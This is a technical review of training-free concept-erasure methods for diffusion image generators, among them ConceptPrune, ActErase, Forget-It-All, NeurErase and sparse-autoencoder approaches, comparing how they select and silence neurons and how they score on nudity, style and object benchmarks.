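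Mansi and colleagues also selected units without using reference prompts. A unit that matters for every image has a large gradient for Van Gogh too, so their method would select it, and silencing it would harm unrelated images. ConceptPrune's comparison with a reference should exclude some of these units.

ConceptPrune also works on a much larger scale than the dog experiment, zeroing about a million weights for one concept. That experiment shows that 14 units do not hold everything the model needs to draw a dog, but a much larger set might.

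The number of neurons also depends on the cut-off used to select them. Mansi and colleagues found 34 neurons with a cut-off of one standard deviation, 15 with two and 7 with three. All three sets led to successful erasure after fine-tuning, which took 300 steps for the smallest set and 70 for the largest.

Researchers have erased the same concept, parachutes, by changing different parts of the network. Li and colleagues treated each linear layer as one unit and compared its activity over time with and without the concept's prompt. They selected six layers and fine-tuned only those, after which a classifier found no parachutes. ConceptPrune removes most parachutes by pruning 16 feed-forward matrices. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues erased the concept by changing one cross-attention block.

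An image generator produces a parachute through a long series of calculations, and disrupting any one of several steps can be enough to remove it. If pruning a set of weights removes the parachute, those weights were necessary under the tested prompts, but the concept could still be stored partly or wholly elsewhere.

### Neurons that serve several concepts

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, are common because a network has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. A layer with 1,280 neurons can have at most 1,280 patterns of activity at right angles to each other, but it can fit far more if the patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

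A layer with only two neurons shows the consequences. Suppose it represents three looks by these patterns of activity:

- photograph: (1, 0)
- Van Gogh: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Monet: (−0.5, −0.87)

Silencing the second neuron turns both painters' patterns into (−0.5, 0), so the rest of the network can no longer distinguish them. Silencing the first neuron removes the photographic look and leaves most of the Van Gogh pattern in place. Silencing either neuron therefore fails to remove only Van Gogh.

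Any method that works on individual neurons or their weights is limited when the model uses the same neurons for several concepts. A better score can find the neurons most closely associated with Van Gogh, but it can't stop the model from using them for other concepts. ConceptPrune shows signs of this problem. When it erased English springers, it also removed a few related dog breeds, and Deng and colleagues found that some weights ranked highly for most of the objects they wanted to erase.

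Pruning single weights instead of whole neurons doesn't solve the problem of concepts sharing neurons, because a neuron's weights all carry the same activation. The problem is worst for similar concepts, whose activation patterns probably overlap most.

### Sparse autoencoders

Several groups have responded by changing the unit they switch off. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of more specific features. Its encoder turns the activation vector h into a longer list of feature values z, of which only a few can be non-zero at once. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector:

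h ≈ z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

Each w is the direction the autoencoder has learned for one feature. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, each feature tends to represent something recognisable. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with three features could learn one for each look. Switching off the Van Gogh feature would then affect an image only when that feature is active, whereas setting a weight to zero removes it for every prompt.

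The autoencoder has to be trained, which takes gradient updates and a large store of recorded activations. These methods are therefore training-free only in the sense that the generator's weights stay fixed, and some of them change those weights too.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, describe a method of this kind, which they tested mainly on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4:

1. Choose a layer. For pairs of prompts with and without a sensitive word, measure how strongly attention links that word to the noun it describes, and subtract how much the word disturbs the rest of the prompt. The tenth layer scored highest.
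2. Train an autoencoder on that layer's activations. Theirs has 3,072 features, four times the length of the activation vector.
3. Score each feature by how often it is active multiplied by its average strength. The features whose score is much higher for sensitive prompts than for harmless ones are the sensitive features.
4. Subtract the sensitive features' contribution from h and run the encoder again. The harmless features whose values change most are the "coupled" ones, which a simple cut would damage.
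5. While the model is generating an image, add up the contributions of the sensitive features to get a vector d, and remove the part of d that overlaps with the coupled features: d* = (I − P)·d, where P is the projection onto the coupled features' directions.
6. Replace h with h − λ·d*, where λ sets the strength. They chose λ = 3 because lower values left some nudity and higher values changed the images too much.

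Suppose d is (3, 4) and the only coupled feature points along (1, 0). Step 5 reduces d to (0, 4), so subtracting it doesn't change the first number, which the coupled feature depends on. But this also leaves in place the part of the sensitive direction that overlaps with the coupled feature. If the two directions were the same, nothing would be left to subtract.

On the I2P prompts, the method reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 646 to 5. The CLIP score on COCO captions barely changed, from 31.34 to 31.33. When Shi and colleagues suppressed the sensitive features without protecting the coupled ones, 17 detections remained and the CLIP score fell to 30.87. They also ran two controls to test whether the sensitive features cause the nudity. Suppressing the same number of random features left 598 detections, and amplifying the sensitive ones raised the count to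 691.

The method worked less well on violence. A classifier found violence in 40.1% of images before erasure and 15.6% after. Violence covers many kinds of scenes, so a small set of features may not capture it.

This is good evidence that the model has fairly specific features for nudity, but they are probably not in the denoiser. The attention scores in step 1 compare words of the prompt, and the activation vectors have 768 numbers, the width of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. The method therefore appears to change how the prompt is encoded before it reaches the denoiser.

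If so, this also changes how to read Chavhan and colleagues' comparison of layers, where pruning the text encoder reduced nudity by only 9.1%. The two studies count nudity differently, but that can't explain such a large gap. The text encoder contained enough information to remove nudity, but pruning weights by their contribution was a poor way to target it.

### One feature or many?

He, Weng and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Single Neuron Works*, arguing that changing one neuron or a few is enough for precise erasure. The "neuron" in their title is a feature of an autoencoder, not a hidden unit of the generator. Their method left 17 detections of nudity on I2P in Shi and colleagues' comparison.

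The answer depends on the concept. *Concept Acupuncturist* finds concept features using autoencoders that another team had trained on cross-attention blocks of SDXL-Turbo, a model that needs only one to four denoising steps. Suppressing a single feature, number 4913 in one block, removed nudity. Suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches was not enough to remove them. Parachutes also depended on many scattered features and were the hardest of the four concepts to erase.

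Similarly, Mansi and colleagues found that pruning a few units was enough to erase a style but not a dog. An object can appear in many shapes and settings, and the model may not need any particular feature to draw it.

Even the nudity feature has side effects. The *Concept Acupuncturist* method multiplies the selected features by a negative number and fine-tunes the block to reproduce the corrected outputs. The change is then part of the weights, so no one can remove it by detaching the autoencoder. When the researchers erased nudity, the person sometimes disappeared from the picture. Milder suppression reduced this problem, and people still appeared normally for unrelated prompts.

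The same researchers used autoencoder features to examine what ConceptPrune changes inside SDXL-Turbo. They listed the 20 most active features before and after erasure, for prompts with the concept and for prompts without it. A perfect edit, which scores 1, would replace every feature on the list for prompts with the concept and none on the other list. An edit that changes nothing or replaces both lists entirely scores 0.5.

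In one comparison, ConceptPrune averaged 0.58 over four concepts, partly because it disturbed the features for unrelated prompts. The researchers' own method scored 0.90. They acknowledge that the measure may favour methods built on autoencoders, but ConceptPrune's low score fits the idea that the weights it prunes serve several concepts.

Ordinary autoencoders don't guarantee one feature per concept either. Two later methods add supervision to get closer to this, which would be unnecessary if concepts already had features of their own. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains the autoencoder with concept labels, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training objective that pushes the features of different concepts apart.

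### Conflicting results for SAeUron

The best-known of these methods is SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), which trains autoencoders on activations from the denoiser and suppresses the features associated with the target concept during image generation. Cywiński and Deja report the best results on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of painting styles and objects, but note that generation takes about 10% longer, that success depends heavily on the quality of the autoencoder, and that accuracy is lower for concepts missing from its training data.

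Independent measurements differ sharply. In Mansi and colleagues' comparison, SAeUron reduced the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 17.9% to 2.4%, while the CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell only from 31.3 to 30.89.

Li and colleagues tested the method on six concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It erased all six in 100% of images, but the mean CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 25.75 to 14.07. Erasing Van Gogh's style also removed apples, cups, sofas, bicycles and dogs from every image, so the 100% erasure rate is little evidence that the method removes only the target concept.

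*Concept Acupuncturist* re-tested SAeUron and found the same collapse on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAeUron erased the concept in 97.4% of images, but its FID, measured here against the original model's images for unrelated prompts, was 267, while the other four methods scored between 65 and 87. On SDXL-Turbo, SAeUron did much less damage but erased the concept in only 43.7% of images with one denoising step and 22.9% with four.

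The setup probably explains much of the collapse. In Li and colleagues' test, the CLIP score was between 12.8 and 14.5 for all six concepts, from nudity to a fish. Switching off features specific to each concept should cause different amounts of damage, so a common fault in the setup is a more likely cause of such similar scores.

SAeUron's collapse may come from a mismatch between its autoencoder and the generator. UnlearnCanvas comes with its own fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, and an autoencoder trained on that model may reconstruct the standard model's activations poorly. Too much suppression could also be the cause, since strong negative scaling distorts images in the *Concept Acupuncturist* experiments. ConceptPrune also collapsed when Li and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion 3, with its CLIP score falling to 15.2.

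This explanation is unconfirmed, and there are reasons to take the re-tests seriously. Li and colleagues used official weights where they could and the released code and settings otherwise, and a second team saw the same failure on the same generator. Someone who applies SAeUron to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the same way could end up with a model that produces no usable images. But if the autoencoder doesn't fit the generator, the re-tests can't show whether its features are specific to their concepts. Finding out would take a re-test with an autoencoder trained on the generator being tested, and a check that attaching it without suppressing any features leaves the images intact.

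## How do later training-free methods pick and silence neurons?

Three later methods follow ConceptPrune in comparing activations with and without the target concept, then switching off part of the network without gradient updates. Unlike the autoencoder methods, they work on the generator's own units. ActErase overwrites activations instead of zeroing weights. Forget-It-All changes the scoring and how it combines masks for several concepts. NeurErase moves the intervention to cross-attention and limits it to the early denoising steps.

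The results for ActErase and Forget-It-All come from the papers that introduced them. Li and colleagues re-tested fifteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ConceptPrune but none of the three later methods discussed here.

### ActErase: overwriting activations

ConceptPrune's last step sets weights to zero. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, leave the weights alone and change the activations while the model runs:

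1. The language model GPT-4 writes ten short captions that contain the target concept, then rewrites each of them without it.
2. The image generator runs on both sets of captions, and the method records the activations in every feed-forward layer.
3. The method scores the activations under both sets with the Wanda formula and marks those that meet two conditions.
4. It averages the activations from the harmless captions over all denoising steps.
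5. Whenever the model generates an image, the method overwrites the marked activations with these averages.

The mask and the patch are

M = (I_s ≥ τ) AND (I_s < I_t)

x_p = M ⊙ x_avg + (1 − M) ⊙ x_t

I_s is the score under the harmless captions, I_t is the score under the captions with the concept, and τ is a threshold. In the second formula, x_t holds the activations for the current prompt, x_avg the harmless averages, and x_p the patched activations that the layer then uses.

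Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 for Van Gogh prompts and 2 for harmless ones, and one of its weights is 0.5. It contributes 3 to an output feature of a Van Gogh picture. ConceptPrune deletes the weight, so the contribution drops to 0. ActErase sets the activation to 2, so the contribution drops to 1, the usual amount for a harmless picture. The difference matters more for a prompt such as "a cat", where ConceptPrune removes the usual contribution of 1 and ActErase keeps it at about 1. But ActErase still makes the neuron's activation constant, so it no longer carries information about other content.

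The second condition of ActErase's mask is the same as ConceptPrune's comparison with the reference. The first differs because ConceptPrune ranks weights by their score under the target prompts, while ActErase applies its threshold to the score under harmless prompts. A neuron that is silent for harmless captions and very active for the concept fails this first condition because its harmless score is near zero, even though it is the best candidate for a concept-specific neuron. As printed, the rule picks neurons that matter for ordinary pictures and matter somewhat more when the concept is present.

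The threshold τ is also hard to interpret. Under the formula, a higher τ should mark fewer activations, but Sun, Zhong and colleagues found that a higher τ patches more of them. The threshold probably stands for the share of scores to mark, so τ = 0.01 marks the top 1%.

The caption pairs are also less closely matched than ConceptPrune's. ConceptPrune's "a cat" and "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" differ only in the words that name the style. Here, GPT-4 was instructed to write a very positive version of each sentence, which may mean the opposite of the original, so the two captions can differ in mood, setting and subject.

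### How much the mask matters

Sun, Zhong and colleagues varied the threshold while erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The unmodified model has an FID of 17.0 and a CLIP score of 31.4 on COCO captions.

| Activations patched | Nudity left | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.01 | 1.9% | 16.65 | 30.4 |
| τ = 0.02 | 0.69% | 36.7 | 29.0 |
| τ = 0.03 | 0.42% | 55.1 | 27.6 |
| All (no mask) | 0.0% | 84.6 | 25.8 |

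Without a mask, every feed-forward layer produces the same output whatever the prompt. The images are much worse, but by CLIP score they still match their captions to some extent, presumably because the attention layers keep working normally.

The useful range of τ is narrow. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 removes about one percentage point of the remaining nudity and more than doubles the FID. For Van Gogh, however, Sun, Zhong and colleagues used τ = 0.02 and got an FID of 15.8, better than the unmodified model's. A user therefore has to tune τ for each kind of concept, as with ConceptPrune's k.

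At τ = 0.01, the patched model has a slightly lower FID than the unmodified model, which they read as a sign that the patch improves image quality. The difference is small, though, and the CLIP score fell by almost one point, so the images matched their captions less well. The patch may also pull images towards the average of harmless scenes, which resemble the everyday photographs in COCO more than an unusual picture does. That would lower the FID without improving individual images.

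Another experiment changed how the mask was chosen but kept its size the same. Wanda scores left 1.9% of the nudity. A combined score from MANU, a pruning method for multimodal language models, left 2.5%, with a slightly better FID. A mask based only on the relative difference between the two activations left 16.6% and also damaged the images. This supports ConceptPrune's ranking by magnitude, even though it tends to select general-purpose neurons. A neuron whose activity changes a lot in relative terms may contribute too little to the image for its removal to matter.

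ActErase's ablations don't include a version that sets the marked activations to zero, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from replacing them instead. Li and colleagues compared zeroing and replacement on whole linear layers selected for each concept. Zeroing the layers' weights lowered the CLIP score from 25.75 to 21.5. Replacing the layers' outputs with those for an empty prompt lowered it to 17.5 and erased slightly less. Replacement therefore doesn't always do less damage than zeroing, and ActErase probably protects the image mainly by using a small mask.

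### Where the patch works, and what it costs

Sun, Zhong and colleagues also applied the patch to cross-attention and to the denoiser's final output. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 665 exposed body parts in images from the unmodified model, 6 after the patch to the feed-forward layers, 206 after the patch to cross-attention and 100 after the patch to the output. The cross-attention patch used settings chosen for the feed-forward layers, so the comparison favours the feed-forward patch. The researchers tuned the output patch separately, but its CLIP score still fell to 25.6, which suggests that concepts are harder to separate in the output.

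The patch also worked on two newer models. The share of nude images fell from 7.04% to 0.43% for SDXL, a larger U-Net model, and from 7.14% to 0.34% for Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer. The CLIP score dropped by almost two points on SDXL and hardly changed on Stable Diffusion 3. FID improved on both, but the unmodified SDXL scored 43.9 in this test, while Deng and colleagues measured 13 to 14 for the same model. The SDXL test probably used fewer or different images, so its FID values are weak evidence of image quality.

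The results are least convincing for objects. For each of the ten ImageNette classes, Sun, Zhong and colleagues report how much of the classifier's original accuracy remains after erasure, both for the erased class and for the other nine. Their main comparison covers only four classes and gives too favourable a picture. When one of those four was erased, the other nine classes kept between 78% and 85% of their accuracy. When one of the remaining six was erased, the other nine kept only 61% on average, according to the appendix. Erasing the cassette player left the other classes with 39%, and the chain saw still appeared in 22% of cases after it was erased.

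ActErase takes about five minutes to collect activations for one concept. Generating 1,000 images with the patch took 800 seconds, compared with 700 seconds for a model fine-tuned with TRCE and 800 seconds for one fine-tuned with STEREO, so the patch adds little time per image. The more important drawback is that the patch has to run alongside the model at every denoising step. Patching only some of the steps gave worse results.

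### Why merged masks grow

A company that removes styles on request will eventually have to erase many of them. ConceptPrune erases multiple concepts by merging their masks, so it zeroes a weight if any concept's mask contains it. If each mask covers 3% of a matrix and the masks are independent, the merged mask for ten concepts covers 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, of the matrix. With 50 concepts, it covers about 78%. The real figure depends on how much the masks overlap.

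Deng and colleagues counted the overlap between their masks for the ten ImageNette classes, which together mark 207,571 weights. Of these, 42,562 are in at least two masks, 6,014 in at least four, 1,348 in at least six and 127 in at least eight. About four-fifths of the marked weights therefore belong to a single class. A very small group is in the masks for most classes, although the classes have little in common. If the masks were independent, hardly any weight would be in six of them.

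Li and colleagues also found overlap when they looked for the linear layers that respond to each of 40 concepts. Different buildings shared many layers, but even some pairs of concepts from different categories had a similarity of up to 0.71, where 1 means identical sets of layers. They concluded that zeroing these layers could affect several concepts and that fine-tuning them is safer.

Erasing several concepts at once is also hard for fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues used their fine-tuning method to erase five concepts together, the average erasure rate fell from 96.2% to 83.9%. Most of the loss came from nudity and churches, whose rates dropped to 65% and 67%.

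### How Forget-It-All scores a weight

Forget-It-All replaces ConceptPrune's score, comparison with the reference, and merging rule, but it still ends by setting weights in the second feed-forward matrix to zero. Like ConceptPrune, it uses "neuron" to mean a single weight.

Deng and colleagues start from the Wanda score and multiply it by a measure of agreement:

U_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖ · |cos(X_j, Y_i)|

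X_j holds the activations of neuron j over all cells and images, and Y_i holds output feature i over the same cells. Their cosine is 1 when the two rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. For example, a neuron with a weight of 0.5 and activations (3, 4) in two cells has an activation norm of 5, so its Wanda score is 2.5. If the output feature is (6, 8), the cosine is 1 and the score stays at 2.5. If the output feature is (4, −3), the cosine and the score are both 0, because other neurons have cancelled everything this one contributed.

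This partly corrects Wanda's main simplification, which is to treat each neuron in isolation. But because the score uses the absolute value of the cosine, a neuron that consistently opposes the output feature gets the same score as one that supports it, although deleting the opposing neuron would strengthen the feature.

The next formula, contrastive concept saliency, compares prompts such as "a golf ball on the table" with prompts such as "a table":

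S_ij = max(0, μ_c − μ_b − σ_b)

Here μ_c and μ_b are the average scores with and without the concept, and σ_b is the standard deviation without it. The σ_b term sets a margin that ConceptPrune lacks. It is unclear how much this margin helps. It should vanish when only one sample is generated per concept, because one sample has no spread, yet Deng and colleagues found that their method worked nearly as well in that case. After they erased ten classes, the classifier still recognised the objects in 2.7% of images with one sample, compared with 1.9% with ten.

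ConceptPrune's merger over time lets a weight onto the list if it qualifies at a single step. Forget-It-All asks for persistence instead. It gives each weight a combined score:

A_ij = ½ · (average of S_ij over the steps) + ½ · (share of steps at which S_ij is in the layer's top 5%)

A weight in the top 5% at only one step out of ten gets 0.05 from the second half of the formula, and a weight in the top 5% at all ten gets 0.5. The formula weights its two halves equally, but their influence on the ranking can differ because the second lies between 0 and 1 before weighting, while the first has the scale of the activations. In a layer with small scores, the ranking therefore depends almost entirely on persistence.

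The method selects a weight only if its combined score ranks in the top r₂ of both its row and the whole layer, where r₂ is usually between 0.7% and 3%. Deng and colleagues call the selected weights concept-sensitive neurons. Unlike in ConceptPrune, a row unrelated to the concept can be left unpruned.

In the experiments, the double test erased more than either ranking alone, leaving only 1.9% of objects recognisable, and gave a slightly lower CLIP score. This is puzzling because the list of weights that pass both rankings can't be longer than the list from either one, so pruning them should erase less and do less harm. The researchers may have adjusted the settings so that all three masks had the same size, which would explain the result.

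### Which weights to spare

Forget-It-All merges the masks by counting. For every weight, it counts how many of the C concept masks contain it, and it sets the weight to zero only if

0 < count < ⌈α·C⌉

The brackets round up to a whole number. With ten objects and α = 0.6, the method zeroes the weights found in one to five masks and keeps those found in six or more. Deng and colleagues call the weights it keeps concept-agnostic neurons, meaning they help generate pictures of all kinds.

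Sparing even a few of them improves the images. With α = 0.8, the method spared 127 of the 207,571 marked weights, and the CLIP score rose from the plain merger's 28.3 to 29.1. With α = 0.4, it spared 6,014 and the score rose to 29.8, but the classifier then recognised the erased objects in 5.2% of images instead of 1.6%. If these counts cover the whole mask, 127 weights can affect ordinary images more than thousands of others do, so the size of a mask is an even poorer guide to its effect.

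The rule assumes that a weight shared by most of the concepts is general-purpose. This is reasonable for concepts as different as a church, a fish and a chain saw, but much less so for ten breeds of dog, because the shared weights may be the ones that draw dogs. The rule would then protect what the user wants to remove. Painters are a milder case. Deng and colleagues found that styles need α = 0.8 for good erasure while 0.6 is enough for objects, which fits the idea that some weights shared by several painters help make a picture look like a painting.

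The rule also fails for short lists. With one concept and α = 0.6, the threshold rounds up to 1, so the rule, read literally, spares every weight and erases nothing. With two concepts, such as "naked" and "sexual", the method would spare the weights that appear in both masks, which are probably the best candidates for removal. A user with one or two concepts has to switch the protection off.

### Results for several concepts

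In Chavhan and colleagues' own test of erasing several objects at once, ConceptPrune left 7% accuracy on the erased classes, and the projection-editing method UCE left 4%. Deng and colleagues ran this kind of test on ImageNette, once targeting all ten classes and once targeting only five.

| Method | Ten erased: accuracy left | Ten erased: CLIP score on COCO | Five erased: accuracy left | Five erased: accuracy on the other five |
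|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 90.3% | 31.4 | 86.3% | 94.3% |
| ConceptPrune | 7.3% | 27.9 | 2.7% | 52.4% |
| UCE | 8.6% | 29.3 | 5.5% | 71.9% |
| Forget-It-All | 1.9% | 29.6 | 2.1% | 76.7% |

ConceptPrune's result for ten classes agrees with the one in its original paper, but UCE did worse here than in that paper's test. ConceptPrune's weakness is that it damages the classes that should survive. After it erased five classes, including the garbage truck and the chain saw, the classifier recognised only 22.5% of the gas pumps. Forget-It-All preserves much more, but recognition of the surviving classes still falls by almost 18 percentage points.

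Part of Forget-It-All's advantage in erasing comes from adjusting its settings for particular classes. ConceptPrune's average for ten classes suffers mainly from the golf ball, which the classifier still found in 33.2% of images, and the gas pump, which it found in 11.4%. Deng and colleagues raised Forget-It-All's r₂ from 0.7% to 3% for three classes, including these two. ConceptPrune's published setting is the same for every object, and a similar adjustment might have helped it too.

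The gap is smaller for styles. When Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso, Leonardo and Dalí were erased together, the average CLIP score for prompts naming one of them was 27.5 with Forget-It-All, 27.9 with ConceptPrune and 31.9 with UCE, where lower means more thorough erasure. ConceptPrune removed Van Gogh and Monet slightly more thoroughly, while Forget-It-All did better on the other three. Forget-It-All produced better images for ordinary captions, with an FID of 16.7 compared with 18.4 for ConceptPrune.

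When erasing only nudity, Forget-It-All reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in images generated from I2P prompts from 743 to 32 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with almost no change in FID or CLIP score. On SDXL it reduced them from 799 to 38, while UCE left 243. Erasing the ten ImageNette classes also worked on SDXL, leaving 3.2% accuracy, compared with 12.6% for UCE.

Deng and colleagues extended the list to 50 objects by adding 40 common ImageNet classes, such as zebras and toasters. They judged the images acceptable for up to 45 concepts and expect quality to suffer when the list reaches the hundreds. ConceptPrune, UCE and Forget-It-All erased concepts more completely as the list grew. This is not necessarily an improvement, because a model that has lost more of its weights draws everything less recognisably, including the targets.

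ActErase merges concepts much as ConceptPrune does. It patches an activation if any concept's mask marks it, and if several masks do, it uses the mean of their harmless averages. Sun, Zhong and colleagues tested the model on ordinary captions after erasing one, three, five and ten objects. The scores barely changed, although the researchers describe a steady decline. FID was 20.9 for one object, 20.1 for five and 21.1 for ten, and the CLIP score stayed between 30.2 and 30.7.

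The effect was more visible when they erased violence, self-harm, sexual content and shocking imagery together. A classifier found violence in 8.5% of the images from the violent prompts, compared with 40.1% for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. But the patched model almost stopped drawing people, probably because all four concepts usually involve them. Some of the apparent safety therefore comes from the lack of people in the images.

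Forget-It-All is fast enough to erase long lists of concepts. Deng and colleagues timed it at 11 seconds for one concept, 113 seconds for ten and 339 seconds for 30. Elsewhere they report about 1.4 minutes for a single concept, so the shorter times may leave out part of the process. Either way, adding a concept takes far less time than fine-tuning.

### NeurErase: silencing neurons in cross-attention

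Chen and colleagues presented NeurErase at the signal-processing conference ICASSP in 2026. According to Li and colleagues, the method identifies concept-related neurons in the value projections of cross-attention and deactivates them during the early denoising steps. Chen and colleagues applied it to the first generation of Stable Diffusion and to SDXL.

Both choices depart from ConceptPrune. In a value projection, the natural unit is one entry of the value vector that W_V computes for each word of the prompt. Because the text vectors don't change between denoising steps, a unit's activation for a given word stays the same, and masks from several steps don't need to be merged. Limiting the pruning to the early steps affects only how the image develops.

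Other groups have had little success pruning the value projections. When Deng and colleagues applied their rule there, the classifier still recognised the ten erased classes in 73.4% of images, compared with 1.9% for the second feed-forward matrix. For nudity, NudeNet found 240 exposed body parts, compared with 32. ConceptPrune's rule also worked less well on the value projections. Both rules were designed for feed-forward layers, so a better way to choose value neurons may still exist.

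Pruning value projections does preserve performance on ordinary captions better than pruning the feed-forward matrix. Deng and colleagues measured CLIP scores of 30.8 and 29.5 respectively, although part of this difference reflects how little pruning the value projections erased.

NeurErase switches its neurons back on after the early steps, which should further protect the rest of the picture. ConceptPrune chooses its weights from the first ten steps but removes them for all 50. Because the prompt still contains the concept's name when NeurErase's neurons return, a painter's brushwork could come back in the later steps, though an object missing from the layout by then may be hard to add. ActErase did best with its patch on throughout, which suggests caution about short interventions, but its patch acts on different layers.

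### Stored weights or run-time code

| Method | What it changes | Where the change is | Denoising steps affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | Weights of the second feed-forward matrix, set to zero | Stored weights | All |
| Forget-It-All | The same kind of weights, except those shared by most of the concepts | Stored weights | All |
| ActErase | Feed-forward activations, replaced by harmless averages | Run-time code | All |
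| NeurErase | Neurons in the cross-attention value projections, switched off | Run-time code | Early steps only |

ActErase and NeurErase have the same weakness as filters when the weights are public, because a user can leave out the extra code. This matters less for a company that runs the model on its own servers. The company can also change which concepts are erased, or remove one from the list after a licensing deal, without keeping several versions of the model.

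ActErase is closer to a change in the weights than it looks. Each output feature i of a feed-forward layer is a sum over the neurons plus a constant, known as the bias:

output_i = Σ_j W2[i, j] · h_j + b_i

If a patch fixes the activation h_j at a constant c_j for every prompt and step, neuron j always contributes W2[i, j] · c_j to output i. The developer could build the patch into the stored weights by adding that amount to each b_i and setting column j of W2 to zero. Seen this way, ActErase is pruning with a correction for the average contribution of the neurons it removes.

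ActErase averages activations over the denoising steps but not over the cells of the image, so the replacement can differ from cell to cell. A bias can't reproduce those differences because it adds the same amount everywhere. Averaging over the cells as well would solve this, though it might reduce image quality. Sun, Zhong and colleagues don't test that version.

NeurErase has no such conversion, because the denoiser uses the same weights at every step, while NeurErase requires value projections that are incomplete in the early steps and complete in the later ones. A developer could store two copies of these matrices and switch between them partway through, but the user would then also have the intact copy.

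## How much of the concept is gone under ordinary prompts?

ConceptPrune removes most of a concept under ordinary prompts, meaning prompts that nobody has optimised to bring the concept back. How much it removes depends on the concept and on who measures it. Chavhan and colleagues found that about 6% of nude images and less than 2% of objects survived, while other teams' results range from nothing left to about a quarter.

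### ConceptPrune's own results

Chavhan and colleagues erased the styles of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso, Leonardo da Vinci and Dalí, one at a time, and tested each erasure on 50 prompts written by ChatGPT. The table shows averages over the five painters. ESD is the fine-tuning method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Selective Amnesia is another fine-tuning method, and MACE combines projection editing with fine-tuning.

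| Method | CLIP similarity (lower is better) | Stricter CLIP-based score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 42.1 | 23.0 |
| ESD | 34.1 | 49.2 |
| UCE | 32.8 | 44.0 |
| MACE | 28.2 | 85.4 |
| Selective Amnesia | 27.1 | 86.9 |
| ConceptPrune | 26.9 | 94.0 |

The stricter score appears to be the share of prompts for which the edited model's image fits the prompt less well than the original model's. Deng and colleagues later wrote this definition as a formula. Even a small drop counts, so a score of 94.0 doesn't mean 94% of the images have lost the style. An edit that changed the pictures at random would score about 50%, so UCE's 44.0 looks like no erasure.

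The two columns are hard to reconcile, however. If only 44% of UCE's images match their prompts less well than before, those images would have to lose an average of at least 21 points to bring the overall average down from 42.1 to 32.8, which is implausible on a scale where ordinary captions score about 31. The baseline of 42.1 probably comes from a different measurement, so comparisons between the edited models are safer than comparisons with the unmodified one.

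ConceptPrune scored 100 for Monet and Picasso, 94 for Leonardo and 92 for Dalí. Its lowest score was 84 for Van Gogh, the painter Chavhan and colleagues had used to tune its settings. Selective Amnesia and another fine-tuning method, Forget-Me-Not, both scored 96 for Van Gogh.

For nudity, the number of I2P prompts that produced it fell from 796 to 47, or by 94.1%. ESD achieved 88% and UCE 85.6%.

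In the object tests, ConceptPrune erased each of the ten ImageNette classes separately. The classifier still recognised the erased object in 1.7% of images on average, compared with 2.7% for UCE, 4.1% for Forget-Me-Not and 12.5% for ESD. Most of ConceptPrune's failures were parachutes, recognised in 7% of images, and churches, recognised in 6%.

ConceptPrune's lead over UCE is fragile because it depends on one class, the garbage truck, which the classifier still found in 14.8% of UCE's images. Without that class, UCE would average 1.5% and ConceptPrune 1.9%. Chavhan and colleagues say they copied the other methods' object results from the original papers, which used Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they repeated their own object experiments on that version. The comparison still involves separate runs by separate teams, and the average gap across all classes is only about five images in 500.

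Chavhan and colleagues also erased the five painters from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL, comparing ConceptPrune only with UCE. The average CLIP similarity was 26.5 for ConceptPrune and 28.5 for UCE on Stable Diffusion 2.0, and 27.5 and 28.9 on SDXL. ConceptPrune therefore erased more on average, though UCE did slightly better on Dalí in SDXL. Without the unmodified models' scores, it is unclear how much of each style survived.

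### Two re-tests

Sun, Zhong and colleagues published the first large re-test in January 2026, along with their new method, ActErase. They compared ActErase with six other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the default settings from each method's official code. For nudity, they used all the I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts of eight kinds. For styles, they used Chavhan and colleagues' prompts for three painters and ran a style classifier on the images. For objects, they reported how much of the classifier's original accuracy remained.

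The re-test supports the original claim about nudity. NudeNet found 665 exposed body parts in images from the unmodified model, 33 after ConceptPrune and 182 after UCE. It found 6 after ActErase and 9 after STEREO, a fine-tuning method that trains against attacks.

In November 2026, Li and colleagues compared CeFlune, their own fine-tuning method, with fifteen existing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose six concepts and had ChatGPT write prompts for each. They generated five images from each prompt with the unmodified model, kept the prompt only if a detector found the concept in all five, and then randomly chose 200 of the remaining prompts for each concept. The table shows erasure rates for four of the methods. RECE is a projection-editing method like UCE.

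| Concept | Unmodified model | UCE | ConceptPrune | RECE | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 25.0% | 79.0% | 85.5% | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0% | 43.5% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 94.5% |
| Church | 1.5% | 43.5% | 76.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Garbage truck | 3.0% | 82.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Parachute | 23.5% | 70.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Tench | 32.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
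| Mean | 14.2% | 68.7% | 88.2% | 92.0% | 96.3% |

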